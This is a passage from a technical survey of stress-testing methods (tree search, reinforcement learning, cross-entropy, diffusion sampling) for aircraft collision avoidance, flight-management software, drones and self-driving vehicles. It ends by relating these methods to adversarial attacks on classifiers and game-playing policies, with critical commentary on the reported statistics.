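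Some of the NMACs that the search found revealed a fault in how the aircraft coordinate. Collision-avoidance systems coordinate in pairs, and according to Katz and colleagues, one aircraft in each pair chooses its direction first and then tells the other "do not climb" or "do not descend". With three aircraft, one can receive "do not climb" from one neighbour and "do not descend" from the other. Normally it stays level while the others pass above and below. In these NMACs, all three received conflicting messages. ACAS X gave them all the same vertical rate to follow, so they kept closing horizontally without separating vertically.

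When Lee and colleagues reported this, the ACAS X developers already knew that pairwise coordination could cause it, and the ACAS X and TCAS teams were working on it. The search therefore found a known fault, but it did so without any information about how the coordination worked, which is some evidence that it could find others.

The probability densities suggest that this coordination failure requires much less unusual flying than other failures. One example, with an NMAC after 38 seconds, has a density of 5.8 × 10⁻⁷. In another three-aircraft encounter, an aircraft was trapped between one below it and one descending from above, and the NMAC came after 39 seconds with a density of 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶. The two paths are almost the same length, so their densities can be roughly compared, and the coordination failure is billions of times more probable given its starting position. Lee and colleagues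 doubt that the trapped aircraft had any good escape.

### Testing one system against another

Differential stress testing looks for encounters in which the system under test fails and a baseline system does not. Engineers replacing TCAS with ACAS X can use it to find what the new system does worse. An ordinary stress test of ACAS X also finds encounters that neither system can handle, which don't help engineers choose between the two.

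It runs two simulators that are identical except that one contains the system under test and the other the baseline. Both receive the same seed at every step. While the two systems behave identically, the pilots in both simulators make the same manoeuvres. Once one system issues an instruction that the other does not, the encounters diverge, and the same seed can produce different manoeuvres in each. The pair accepts seeds just as a single simulator does, so the tree search needs no changes.

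Only the reward is different. At the end of a run, the algorithm receives the ordinary reward for the system under test minus that for the baseline. During the run, it receives the log-probabilities from both simulators. It therefore gets a high reward when the pair of aircraft using the system under test collides, the pair using the baseline passes at a safe distance, and both sets of manoeuvres are plausible.

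The subtraction makes the bonus for a failure more important than in an ordinary stress test, where a run without a failure never gets a positive reward at the end. Suppose ACAS X has an NMAC while TCAS keeps the aircraft 500 feet apart. Ignoring the log-probabilities, this run scores the bonus plus 500. In another run, the aircraft pass 600 feet apart with ACAS X and 1,600 feet apart with TCAS, so the score is 1,000 although nothing has gone wrong. If the bonus is below 500, the algorithm will favor the harmless run.

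Lee and colleagues tested a newer build of ACAS X against TCAS version 7.1, using 2,700 starting positions with 3,000 runs each. They kept the ten best paths from each starting position, 27,000 in all, then repeated the experiment with the two systems swapped.

| System that fails | System that does not | Paths with an NMAC | Starting positions they came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | TCAS | 28 | 10 |
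| TCAS | ACAS X | 39 | 22 |

The search found 39 per cent more NMACs for TCAS than for ACAS X (39 against 28). Lee and colleagues find this reassuring because it agrees with direct simulations, in which ACAS X is also safer. The counts are too small to support much more than that agreement. Even if all 67 paths were independent, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance more than one time in five.

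The ten best paths from each starting position come from the same search and may be small variations on a single failure, so they are not independent. The number of starting positions is a better guide. If both systems were equally likely to fail in this way, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would still occur about one time in 20, so the result is weak evidence in favour of ACAS X. The split also reflects how often a search of 3,000 runs succeeds, which depends on how easily the search can find each system's failures as well as on how common they are. The direct simulations, with millions of encounters, are a much better basis for comparing the risks.

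The individual encounters are more informative to an engineer than the counts, because the two systems fail in different ways. Katz and colleagues explain that TCAS assumes both aircraft will keep flying in a straight line and applies a large set of rules to the result. ACAS X looks up the cost of each possible instruction in a table its designers computed in advance, allowing for uncertainty about what the aircraft will do next. When two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, the table often favours waiting until it is clearer which will be higher.

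Waiting avoids many unnecessary alerts. In one set of 293,101 simulated encounters, ACAS X alerted 121,267 aircraft and TCAS alerted 252,656. But late alerts work badly when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. In one of the NMACs that occurred only with ACAS X, two aircraft approached each other vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second, fast enough to cover 350 feet during the pilot's five-second delay. ACAS X instructed both pilots to level off, but the aircraft crossed before they could. It then strengthened its instructions in the original direction, which brought the aircraft back together. TCAS issued no instruction in this encounter, and the aircraft passed safely.

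In another encounter, an aircraft turned while climbing at more than 80 feet per second. TCAS resolved this encounter by alerting both pilots earlier. The density of this path is 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, far higher than for the other examples, but it doesn't account for how unlikely the starting position was. Lee and colleagues call such encounters very rare in operation.

In many of the failures that occurred only with TCAS, the system reversed its instructions. In one, two aircraft flew almost straight at each other at the same altitude. TCAS issued its first instructions just as they crossed in altitude, so obeying them brought the aircraft closer together vertically. TCAS then reversed the instructions, but the aircraft crossed again before the pilots responded. Following the reversal made them cross a third time, when the NMAC occurred. ACAS X gave its instructions slightly earlier and did not change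 them. Lee and colleagues suggest that better tracking may explain the difference. Both systems must estimate the other aircraft's vertical speed from altitudes reported in 25-foot steps, and ACAS X uses a more accurate method.

Given this pattern, developers can check how ACAS X handles fast climbs and descents, regardless of the exact number of failures. The results were also part of the case for certifying ACAS X.

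### A system that plans flight paths

An encounter between aircraft unfolds step by step, and each step gives the search algorithm some reward. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* instead applies tree search to software that produces its whole output at once. The software turns a list of waypoints into a detailed flight path. It is part of a flight management system, the onboard computer that plans an aircraft's route, and came from a commercial product still in development.

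The disturbances are the positions of 12 waypoints between San Francisco and Los Angeles, and the wind at each. The length of a turn should equal its angle times its radius, and a failure occurs when the length the software computes is off by more than 10 feet. The algorithm adds one waypoint at a time but runs the software only after the list is complete, because each run takes a lot of computation. The tree search still works because step 5 passes the final reward back to every earlier choice.

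The miss distance d is 100 × ln(10 / e), where e is the largest error in feet. It is zero at the 10-foot threshold, positive for smaller errors and negative for larger ones. The reward for a run without a failure is log p − d, where p is the probability density of the waypoints and winds. The reward for a run with a failure is 100 × (log p − d).

Multiplying by 100 is meant to raise the reward for failures, but it lowers the reward when log p − d is negative. For example, a flight plan with log p = −250 and an error of 50 feet, which is a failure, scores about −8,900. A plan with the same log p and a harmless error of a tenth of a foot scores about −710, so the search favors it. At this probability, a failure earns a positive reward only if the error exceeds about 120 feet, so the reward steers the search away from smaller failures. According to the study, the reward may not suit other problems.

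The study compared tree search with random simulation, the cross-entropy method, and routes from a database of real airways that the developers already used for testing. Each method had 5,000 runs.

| Method | Runs with a failure | First failure at run |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 4,394 | 61 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | 249 |
| Random simulation | 5 | 128 |
| Routes from the database | 0 | none |

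Tree search made the software fail in 88 per cent of its runs, but most of those runs probably repeat a few failures. Many of the failures came from two identical waypoints in a row, and some may differ only slightly, according to the study. Tree search behaved much like random simulation until about run 500, then returned to failures it had already found. Each method had only one trial, so the difference between first failures at runs 61 and 128 could easily be luck.

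A change to the rollouts probably accounts for much of the 88 per cent. Halfway through each rollout, the algorithm inserts the best seed it has found so far. In this simulator, a seed determines where a waypoint lies relative to the one before it. A seed that puts one waypoint almost on top of another will do so wherever the algorithm inserts it, so a single lucky find can cause failures in thousands of later runs. Random simulation did not reuse seeds in this way. Moss (2021) repeats the study in *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems* and agrees that inserting the best seed speeds up the search for failures.

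The study also reports that the failures found by tree search were more probable than those found by random simulation. It defines the comparison as a ratio of two log-likelihoods and gives 13.1 for tree search and 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁶¹ for the cross-entropy method. Both values make sense as ratios of the likelihoods themselves. The second cannot be a ratio of log-likelihoods, because a plot by Moss shows that the failures have log-likelihoods of a few hundred below zero.

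On that reading, the failures from tree search were about 13 times as probable as those from random simulation, a difference of 2.6 units of log-likelihood. This difference could be due to chance, because random simulation found only five failures, and the log-likelihoods of random flight plans, with four random numbers at each of 12 waypoints, have a standard deviation of about 5. Such a small gain is consistent with the limits of rollouts, which can find a failure but have no efficient way to make it more probable.

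The software had no failures on the database routes, which follow real airways. The smallest miss distance there was 411, which corresponds to an error of about two inches, far below the 10-foot threshold. The software failed on flight plans with waypoints much closer together than usual. In one example, two waypoints lay about 490 feet apart, and the software drew a turn that overshot its end by about three nautical miles. These failures would matter in service if a pilot or another computer could enter such a plan and the rest of the flight management system did not catch the error.

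### Drones and flight tests

Tree search also works without a probability model. Researchers at the aerospace laboratory ONERA and at Airbus tried it for plain falsification of flight-control software (Delmas, Loquen and colleagues, 2019, *An Evaluation of Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Property Falsification*). *Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) combines tree search with a conventional optimisation method.

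More recent work on drones is also falsification. In the UAV Testing Competition, which began in 2024, entrants write programs that place box-shaped obstacles along a drone's route. These programs test PX4-Avoidance, open-source software that uses a drone's cameras to steer it around obstacles. A test counts as dangerous if the drone comes within 1.5 metres of an obstacle. One entry, TUMB, uses Monte Carlo tree search to arrange the obstacles. The obstacles do not move, so the choices in its tree are parts of a layout rather than events in time. The competition scores programs on how close the drone comes to obstacles and how varied the tests are, but not on how likely such arrangements are in practice. Rewarding variety discourages the repetition that inflated the count in the flight-management study.

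Simulation time is a serious obstacle here. *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025) reports that a single test takes several minutes. At three minutes each, the 2,000 runs that the aircraft study used for one starting position would take 100 hours. The 2025 paper's competition entry avoids most of the simulation time by estimating the drone's path with a simplified simulator, which is about ten times faster, before running the full one.

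In *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026) replace the simulator with a neural network for most of the search. They simulated 2,716 random arrangements of two obstacles and trained the network to predict how close the drone would come to an obstacle. Their program then generates large batches of arrangements, keeps those with a predicted distance below 1.5 metres, and selects a varied set to run in the full simulator. On average, 42 per cent of the selected tests were dangerous, compared with about 10 per cent of random ones.

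The 42 per cent figure excludes the 2,716 simulations used for training. Random testing, at a rate of 10 per cent, would have produced about 270 dangerous tests in that many simulations, so the network overtakes it only after about 850 further tests. To get more use from the training, Shrinah and colleagues reuse the network on other routes, rotating and shifting each route until one of its straight segments matches the training route. This works less well when the new flight path differs in character, because the drone's response also depends on its speed and on what it did before it reached the segment.

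*Real-Time Flight Test Maneuver Selection with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) applies tree search to real flights instead of simulated ones. It chooses manoeuvres for flight tests, where the aim is to learn about an aircraft rather than to make it fail. Flight time is limited, and a manoeuvre that uses a lot of it early on can rule out a more informative one later. Tree search can take this into account because it plans several manoeuvres ahead instead of always picking the best next one.

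## Testing driving systems with deep reinforcement learning

Unlike tree search, a neural network can learn how large each disturbance should be. In 2018, Koren and colleagues tried both methods on the pedestrian crossing and concluded that the network finds more probable collisions than tree search does, with far fewer simulator calls.

### How a network picks disturbances

The network takes a description of the current situation, such as the pedestrians' relative positions and velocities, and returns an average value for each disturbance. The algorithm then draws each disturbance from a bell curve centered on its average, so it also tries nearby values. Training adjusts the width of the curve too, but the width does not depend on the situation.

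Training repeats three steps:

1. The algorithm runs a batch of simulations with the current network.
2. For each disturbance a in a situation s, it estimates the advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Q is the total reward expected after that disturbance, and V is the total reward expected from s if the network chooses as usual.
3. It changes the network so that disturbances with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

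The third step is a policy gradient, which changes the average μ of a disturbance with variance σ² in proportion to A(s, a) × (a − μ)/σ². Suppose the network outputs an average sideways acceleration of 0.2 metres per second squared and the random draw is 0.3. The average then moves up towards 0.3 if the run goes better than expected, and down if it goes worse. Koren and colleagues use trust region policy optimization, which limits how far one batch can change the policy.

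A neural network uses the same weights in every situation, so adjusting them for a pedestrian 10 metres from the car also affects its output at 10.5 metres. Tree search cannot generalise in this way because it treats every sequence of seeds separately. But the network's early suggestions are no better than guesses, and it may need thousands of runs to improve on them.

### The crosswalk experiment

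The car in the 2018 experiment uses the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a standard formula for following the vehicle ahead at a safe distance. Koren and colleagues modified it to treat the nearest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle ahead. A crossing pedestrian barely moves in the car's direction of travel, so the formula makes the car stop at the crossing.

There are three scenarios. In two of them, a single pedestrian walks towards the car's lane at 1.4 metres per second, starting either 2 or 4 metres from the lane's centre. The third adds another pedestrian to the 2-metre scenario, crossing from the opposite side and starting 5 metres from the lane's centre.

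These distances make the scenarios differ greatly in difficulty. In later versions of the test, the car starts 35 metres away and takes 3.1 seconds to reach the pedestrian's path, during which a pedestrian walks 4.4 metres. The pedestrian who starts 2 metres from the centre of the lane would by then be 2.4 metres past it, and would have to turn or slow down to be hit. The one who starts 4 metres away would be almost exactly in front of the car without doing anything unusual.

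Both methods found collisions in all three scenarios. From the 2-metre start, tree search made the pedestrian nearly stop and then turn sharply into the car, while the network found a smoother path with less acceleration. From the 4-metre start, the pedestrian hardly deviated from a normal walk. This is the only collision that Koren and colleagues blame on the car, because it ignores pedestrians until they are in the road. *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (Karunakaran, Berrio and colleagues, 2022) later added a formal model of responsibility to the reward for a similar crossing.

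### Did the network need under 1 per cent of the calls?

Koren and colleagues compare the methods by the number of simulator steps each one uses. They state that the network needed less than 1 per cent as many steps as tree search, but their figures support this in only two of the three scenarios.

| Scenario | Tree search, published calls | Tree search, average single run | Network | Network as share of published calls |
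|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m | 491 million | 4.91 million | 0.8 million | 0.16% |
| One pedestrian, 4 m | 1.85 million | 0.0185 million | 0.8 million | 43% |
| Two pedestrians | 1,610 million | 16.1 million | 1 million | 0.06% |

The published tree-search counts are also 100 times the average number of calls in a single search, because Koren and colleagues multiplied the average over 100 runs by 100 to represent the number of calls needed for confidence in the result. They did not multiply the network's count, although its training is also random. Compared with a single tree search, the network needed about 16 per cent of the calls from the 2-metre start and 6 per cent with two pedestrians, but 43 times as many from the 4-metre start.

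The counts also differ in a way that favours tree search. Its count stops at the first collision, whereas the network's count covers training until it converged on a solution. The network's count is also nearly the same in every scenario, which suggests it depends more on the length of training than on how hard the collision is to find. The experiment therefore supports a saving of perhaps 6 to 16 times in the harder scenarios, and none where an ordinary walk already leads to a collision.

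### Sensor noise and linked pedestrians

The network's collisions also scored better. The scores below come from the proxy for log-probability described earlier, and values closer to zero are better.

| Scenario | Tree search | Tree search, sensor noise removed | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m | −131 | −71 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m | −38 | −15 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | −161 | −104 | −52 |

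Koren and colleagues obtained the middle column by recalculating the score as if every sensor error had been zero. This removes 87 per cent of the gap between the methods in the scenario with the 2-metre start, and about half of the gap in the one with two pedestrians. Most of the collisions depend on how the pedestrian moves, so the sensor errors mainly add to the penalty.

Tree search cannot easily remove them, because each seed produces random values for all the disturbances at once. The chance that four normally distributed errors all fall within a tenth of a standard deviation of zero is about one in 25,000, and this would have to happen at every step. The network can learn an average error of zero and a narrow spread around it. The proxy's bias against small disturbances exaggerates the difference in the table.

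Seeds cause a second problem when there are two pedestrians. A single seed sets all twelve numbers for a time step, six for each pedestrian. If it gives one pedestrian a useful movement and the other a pointless burst of speed, tree search must accept or reject both. In the best path it found, the pedestrian who was not hit held course at first, then accelerated hard towards the far side of the road. The network gave that pedestrian a slight turn at the start and almost no acceleration afterwards.

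An engineer could reduce this problem without a neural network, for example by giving each pedestrian a separate seed. The comparison is also uneven because the network received the positions and velocities in the simulator, while tree search received only its own past seeds.

### A network with memory

The 2018 network needs access to the simulator's state, and it has to be trained again for each starting position. Koren and Kochenderfer addressed both limitations with a recurrent network, which carries numbers from one time step to the next as a form of memory.

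At each step, this network receives only its last chosen disturbance and the run's starting conditions, not the current position of the car or pedestrian. As in tree search, the sequence of past choices represents the simulator's state, and the network can learn to keep track of the relevant information. It does this with long short-term memory (LSTM) layers, whose gates control what it stores and discards.

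Each training run begins from random starting conditions. The pedestrian starts up to 1 metre either side of the crossing's centre line, 2 to 6 metres from the origin across the road, and walks at up to 2 metres per second. The car starts 26 to 44 metres away at 8.3 to 14 metres per second. One network therefore covers the full ranges of all five quantities. Running a separate search for each combination of starting values would require 32 searches with two values per quantity, or 243 with three.

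Koren and Kochenderfer compared the methods at the centres of those 32 regions. Each score is the negative of the total Mahalanobis distance, so a score closer to zero means smaller disturbances.

| Method | Regions with a collision | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 21 of 32 | −192.92 | −145.80 |
| 2018 network, one per start | 29 of 32 | −229.80 | −139.38 |
| Recurrent network, one per start | 30 of 32 | −236.25 | −125.51 |
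| Recurrent network for all starts, tested at the centres | 25 of 32 | −148.48 | −98.85 |
| Recurrent network for all starts, best start in each region | 32 of 32 | −133.86 | −91.67 |

The recurrent network did about as well as the 2018 network, although it had no access to the simulator's state. Training it on all starting conditions together gave much better scores, probably because each start provided information about the others. But the jointly trained network missed 7 of the 32 centres, while the networks trained for individual starts missed only 2. An engineer who needs to know whether a particular start can end in a collision should still run a search for that start.

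The 100 per cent in the last row comes from an easier test, in which the network could try many starts within a region and keep the best. The average scores are also hard to compare, because each covers a different set of collisions. Tree search has a better average than either network trained for one start, but that may be because it failed in the regions where a collision requires large disturbances.

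The shared network settled after about 100 training rounds, while the set of separate networks was still improving after 500. Koren and Kochenderfer give a batch size of 500,000 time steps, so 100 rounds amount to 50 million steps, over 60 times as many as the 2018 network used for one start. But they also say that a batch contains 1,000 runs of 50 steps, which would be only 50,000 time steps, so the true total may be 5 million.

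### A commercial truck planner

The crossing tests used driving software with an obvious weakness. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied AST to the planner of a commercial self-driving truck developed by Torc Robotics. In the test, another vehicle merges into the truck's lane, and the algorithm controls the error in the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position.

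Random errors caused no collision in 2,000 runs, which puts the failure rate below about 0.15 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. IDM, the formula that controlled the car in the 2018 experiment, crashed in 40.1 per cent of random runs. After 1,000 training runs, AST caused a collision in 94.6 per cent of 300 further runs. It caused a collision in every run when Warner and colleagues moved the merging point 5 metres in either direction.

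Training took only nine hours, partly because Warner and colleagues used a different learning algorithm, soft actor-critic. It stores past time steps and learns from them repeatedly, whereas trust region policy optimization uses each batch for one update. Soft actor-critic also rewards the policy for staying somewhat random, which helps it keep exploring.

The failure rate depended heavily on the learning rate used. In trials of 300 runs, it was 96 per cent at learning rates of 0.0001 and 0.0003, but 3 per cent at 0.00005 and 0.001. An engineer who had tried only 0.00005 or 0.001 could easily have concluded that the planner was much safer than it is.

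AST also did poorly at its main task, finding probable failures. Its collisions had an average log-probability of −2,870. Warner and colleagues compared it with diffusion-based failure sampling, which trains a generative model on the most dangerous runs found so far and draws new runs from it. Only about 3 per cent of that method's runs ended in a collision, but those collisions averaged −1,491, about as probable as ordinary random runs. An unlucky pattern of normal-sized position errors can therefore make the truck crash, but AST found a pattern of much larger errors.

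The policy finds one way to cause a crash and keeps repeating it, which Warner and colleagues call mode collapse. The errors AST introduced first shifted the other vehicle to the right, although the collision only required a shift to the left. The shift to the right lowers the log-probability, so a fully converged search would have removed it. In the trials, a smaller penalty for runs without a collision produced fewer failures, but they were more probable.

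### Learning to drive the surrounding vehicles

A tester can also control another vehicle and try to provoke a crash, instead of changing what a car perceives. Chang, Vargas and colleagues trained such a vehicle with soft actor-critic in *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* (AAMAS 2026). It drives ahead of several cars with adaptive cruise control and has to make them crash while staying safe itself. In one of the two scenarios, the cars form a platoon in a single lane, and in the other they can change lanes on a highway.

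The network receives 346 numbers from simulated laser scanners and controls the accelerator and steering. It earns small rewards for speed and forward progress, and a final reward that depends on whether it caused a crash. The reward contains no probability term, so the method is a form of falsification. The baseline is the cross-entropy method, which adjusts the parameters of a scripted manoeuvre. Each method ran 1,000 simulations in each of four repeats.

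| Scenario and method | Crashes per 1,000 simulations | Seconds per simulation | Crashes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platoon, cross-entropy | 528 | 3.6 | 528 |
| Platoon, soft actor-critic | 104 | 7.3 | 51 |
| Highway, cross-entropy | 118 | 2.2 | 193 |
| Highway, soft actor-critic | 155 | 7.2 | 77 |

Chang and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as more sample-efficient on the highway, where it found 31 per cent more crashes than the cross-entropy method in the same number of simulations. But each simulation took more than three times as long, so the cross-entropy method found about two and a half times as many crashes per hour. In the platoon, the cross-entropy method was about ten times as fast. The scripted manoeuvre probably suits the single lane well, because an attacker there needs to do little more than brake and accelerate.

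The results on diversity are mixed. Chang and colleagues use two measures of how evenly the crashes cover the range of possible features, such as which vehicles collided. In the platoon, reinforcement learning did slightly better on both. On the highway, it did better on one (0.83 against 0.852, where lower is better) and clearly worse on the other (0.147 against 0.092). Its highway crashes were more severe, with a risk score of 0.402 against 0.233. Chang and colleagues consider its manoeuvres more realistic because they were closer to a normal driver's, but these differences are smaller than the variation between repetitions.

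Random testing can be surprisingly hard to beat. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Biagiola et al., 2024) repeated a study in which a reinforcement-learning tester called MORLOT had found far more violations than random testing. For MORLOT, the original code had counted any collision that the simulator's sensors detected, but for random testing it had counted a collision only when the calculated distance between the vehicles reached zero. When the same rule was applied to both, MORLOT found an average of 6.15 violations on a straight route and random testing found 6.20. The difference was not significant on this route or on the two others.

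MORLOT stores what it has learned in a table with one row per situation. Because 19 continuous quantities describe each situation, MORLOT almost never encountered the same one twice. Giamattei and colleagues replaced the table with a neural network that estimates the value of each action, and trained it only to make the tested car hit the vehicle in front. The network caused about twice as many collisions as random testing on two routes, but fewer on a route with a left turn.

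The network did poorly on that route because its reward at every step was higher the closer the two vehicles were. It learned to steer the front vehicle back towards the tested car, which rarely led to a crash there. The random tester's steering commands mostly cancelled out, so its vehicle drove straight on, hit an obstacle at the bend and stopped partly in the lane. The tested car then ran into that vehicle.

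Goals can also conflict. *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of agent for testing driving software. Agents that tracked each goal separately tended to find more violations, and more varied ones, while agents that received a single averaged reward tended to find more severe violations.

### Starting positions and unavoidable crashes

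How the attacker drives matters less if it starts too far away to interact with the tested car. Many tests take their opening scenes from recorded traffic, which is often uneventful. In the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, the recording car never moves in 20.44 per cent of the recordings, and 30.39 per cent of opening scenes have no other road user within 10 metres of it.

Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes*, therefore use reinforcement learning to choose where one extra vehicle starts and where it is heading. An ordinary driving policy then controls the vehicle. Their generative model first learns to produce realistic scenes from the recordings, and reinforcement learning adjusts only the part that places the extra vehicle. A collision earns the full reward of 1 if the front of the tested car hits something while the car is moving. Near misses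 earn less, and a crash with the extra vehicle within the first second counts as an invalid scene. A penalty for deviating from the original model keeps the placements realistic, much as the log-probability does in AST. The method increased the rate of collisions attributed to the tested car across 12 combinations of driving policies.

Other recent work uses learned attackers to show how driving policies differ. In *Evaluation as Evolution*, a 2026 study of traffic produced by a generative model, a rule-based planner that strictly keeps to its lane was most vulnerable to side impacts, while IDM's collisions were spread evenly over the front, sides and rear. A hybrid policy failed less often, but it collided at a relative speed of 19.7 metres per second, much higher than the other policies.

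Developers also train driving software against these attackers. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) alternates between improving the attacker and improving the driver. To save simulation time, it scores possible attacks by checking their geometry against the driver's earlier responses. An attacker that is too strong can create situations that no driver could resolve, and according to *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026), practising on these makes the software worse at completing ordinary journeys. *SaFeR* (2026) addresses this by restricting the attacker to situations that a car can still escape, which it learns to identify from existing data.

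### Choosing a solver

Tree search suits a test with one starting position, a simulator that accepts only seeds, and too little computing time to train a network. It needs no training, has few settings, and can find an easy failure quickly. *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026) still uses it for driving. Tree search performs worst when a probable failure requires many disturbances to stay close to zero.

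Deep reinforcement learning is the better choice when the size of each disturbance matters, when several road users need separate control, or when one policy has to cover many starting positions. Engineers need enough simulation time to try several settings and repeat the training, because a single failed attempt is weak evidence about the system under test. A recurrent network is useful when the simulator does not expose its state.

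Both methods tend to repeat the failures they find, and *PCASim* (2026) criticises them for limited diversity and inefficiency. In the truck test, diffusion-based sampling found more varied and more probable failures but needed more computation to find each one. If a few parameters can describe the dangerous manoeuvre, as in the platoon, the cross-entropy method is likely to be faster than any of these. Random simulation is worth running alongside the chosen method, with the same time limit and the same rule for counting collisions.

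## How stress testing corresponds to adversarial attacks

In the truck test, the algorithm altered the position that the planner received for another vehicle until the truck crashed. An attack on an image classifier similarly alters pixels until the classifier gives the wrong label. Under some probability models the two searches are the same optimisation problem, although their results can mean very different things.

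### Matching the terms

A smallest-change attack looks for the least alteration that fools the model. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, state it for an image x and a classifier f. The attacker looks for the change δ that

minimises the distance between x and x + δ, subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x).

A bounded attack instead looks for the most harmful change whose size is within a fixed limit ε. In both cases, the attacker must choose how to measure size. The L2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the L1 size is the sum of the absolute changes, and the L∞ size is the largest change to any pixel.

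AST resembles a smallest-change attack, with improbability in place of distance. Falsification within fixed limits resembles a bounded attack.

| Adversarial attack | Stress test |
|---|---|
| Model | System under test, together with its simulated surroundings |
| Original input | Run in which every disturbance takes its average value |
| Perturbation | Sequence of disturbances |
| Size of the perturbation | Improbability of the sequence |
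| Wrong output | Failure event |
| Model's remaining confidence in the right answer | Miss distance |
| Queries to the model | Runs of the simulator |

If the undisturbed run already ends in a collision, the smallest disturbance needed is zero, just as an attacker doesn't need to change an image that the classifier already mislabels. The pedestrian crossing with the 4-metre start came close to this case.

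A stress tester usually has worse access to the system than someone attacking a classifier. Querying a classifier takes one pass through a neural network, while a stress test has to simulate a whole run, which took several minutes in the drone competition. A white-box attacker can also calculate how each pixel affects the model's error. To do the equivalent, a stress tester would need to know how the outputs of the tracker, the control software and the vehicle's physics change with their inputs, and a compiled program such as the ACAS X prototype does not provide that information.

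### When the two problems are identical

Suppose a run involves N random numbers in total, x₁ to x_N, each drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with average 0 and variance σ². The log-density of the whole sequence is

log p(x) = −(x₁² + x₂² + … + x_N²) / 2σ² − (N/2) log(2πσ²).

The last term is the same for every path of the same length. The rest depends only on the sum of squares, which is the squared L2 size. The most likely failure is therefore the one with the smallest L2 size, so AST solves the same problem as a smallest-change attack, with the entire simulation in place of the classifier.

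If the variances differ, the engineer can divide each number by its standard deviation and take the L2 norm of the result. At the pedestrian crossing, sideways acceleration has a tenth of the variance of the other disturbances, so a given sideways acceleration counts as much as another disturbance about 3.2 times as large.

The correction described earlier for long runs, which measures each step relative to its most probable disturbance, removes the last term. The equivalence then holds for paths of any length, with the missing steps of a shorter path counted as zeros.

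Now suppose instead that each number is uniformly distributed between −ε and ε. Every sequence inside this box has the same density, (1/(2ε))^N, and every sequence outside it has a density of zero. All the failures in the box are equally likely, so AST only has to find one of them. This search is both falsification and a bounded attack with an L∞ limit of ε.

Choosing a probability model therefore amounts to choosing a measure of size. The Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, leads to the L1 size and so favours a few large disturbances over many small ones. Koren and Kochenderfer used the proxy score −M, which adds up the L2 sizes of the separate steps without squaring them. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, which puts an attack inside a stress test, the probability of an altered camera image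 depends only on the L∞ size of the alteration.

The most likely failure gives little information about the overall failure rate, which can vary widely even when the distance to that failure is the same. Suppose the most likely failure, which is the nearest one, lies 5 standard deviations from the undisturbed run. If a flat boundary separates safe runs from failures, about one random run in 3.5 million fails, however many random numbers there are. But if every run more than 5 standard deviations away fails, then in an encounter with 300 random numbers nearly all random runs fail, because the numbers' combined L2 size is typically about 17.

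### Where the match ends

Corso and colleagues write the simulation as a single function that turns a sequence of disturbances into a sequence of states. In that form, a stress test has a very long input. Feedback makes the function harder to search because the system's reaction to each disturbance changes the effect of the next. A classifier has failed as soon as it mislabels one image, but a car that misjudges a pedestrian's position at one step receives a new measurement at the next and may still brake in time.

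An attacker's limit ε also differs from a probability model. Researchers usually choose ε so that people will not notice the change, which has little to do with how often such a change occurs. A passing cloud darkens every pixel in a camera image, which is a large change in any of the three measures but happens every day. A pattern of tiny changes selected pixel by pixel is much smaller but almost never arises by chance.

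Many events in a stress test happen to physical objects. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) point out that pedestrians and other drivers can affect a car's camera image only through their actions. They cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. The crossing test includes both physical disturbances in the pedestrian's movements and sensor errors.

A wrong output and a failure event can each occur without the other. A tracker may place a pedestrian a metre from their true position, and the car may stop anyway. A pedestrian may step into the road so late that the car hits them even though all its software worked correctly. Only the first case would be a success for an attack on the tracker, and only the second would be a success for a stress test.

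### Attacks on what a policy observes

Attacks on trained policies resemble stress tests more than attacks on classifiers do, because a policy acts repeatedly. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) altered the screen images that neural networks received while playing four Atari games. They had trained the networks with three algorithms, including trust region policy optimisation, which Koren and colleagues later used for the crossing.

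In many cases, changing each pixel by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 cut the score by half or more. Such a change disappears when the image is stored in the usual 8-bit format. The L1 attacks did the most damage, and in Pong the best one drew a false ball below the real one. Part of their advantage comes from the limits Huang and colleagues set, which allowed the L1 attacker the same total change as the L∞ attacker but let it concentrate that change in a few pixels. For an input of four 84-by-84 images, the total is enough to turn 28 pixels from black to white.

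Huang and colleagues also attacked networks without access to their internals, using changes they had calculated for another network trained on the same game. These attacks were weaker, but for most games they still lowered the score significantly, even when the two networks used different learning algorithms.

Random noise is a poor test of this vulnerability. In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos (2017) found that adversarial changes were about ten times as effective as random noise against policies.

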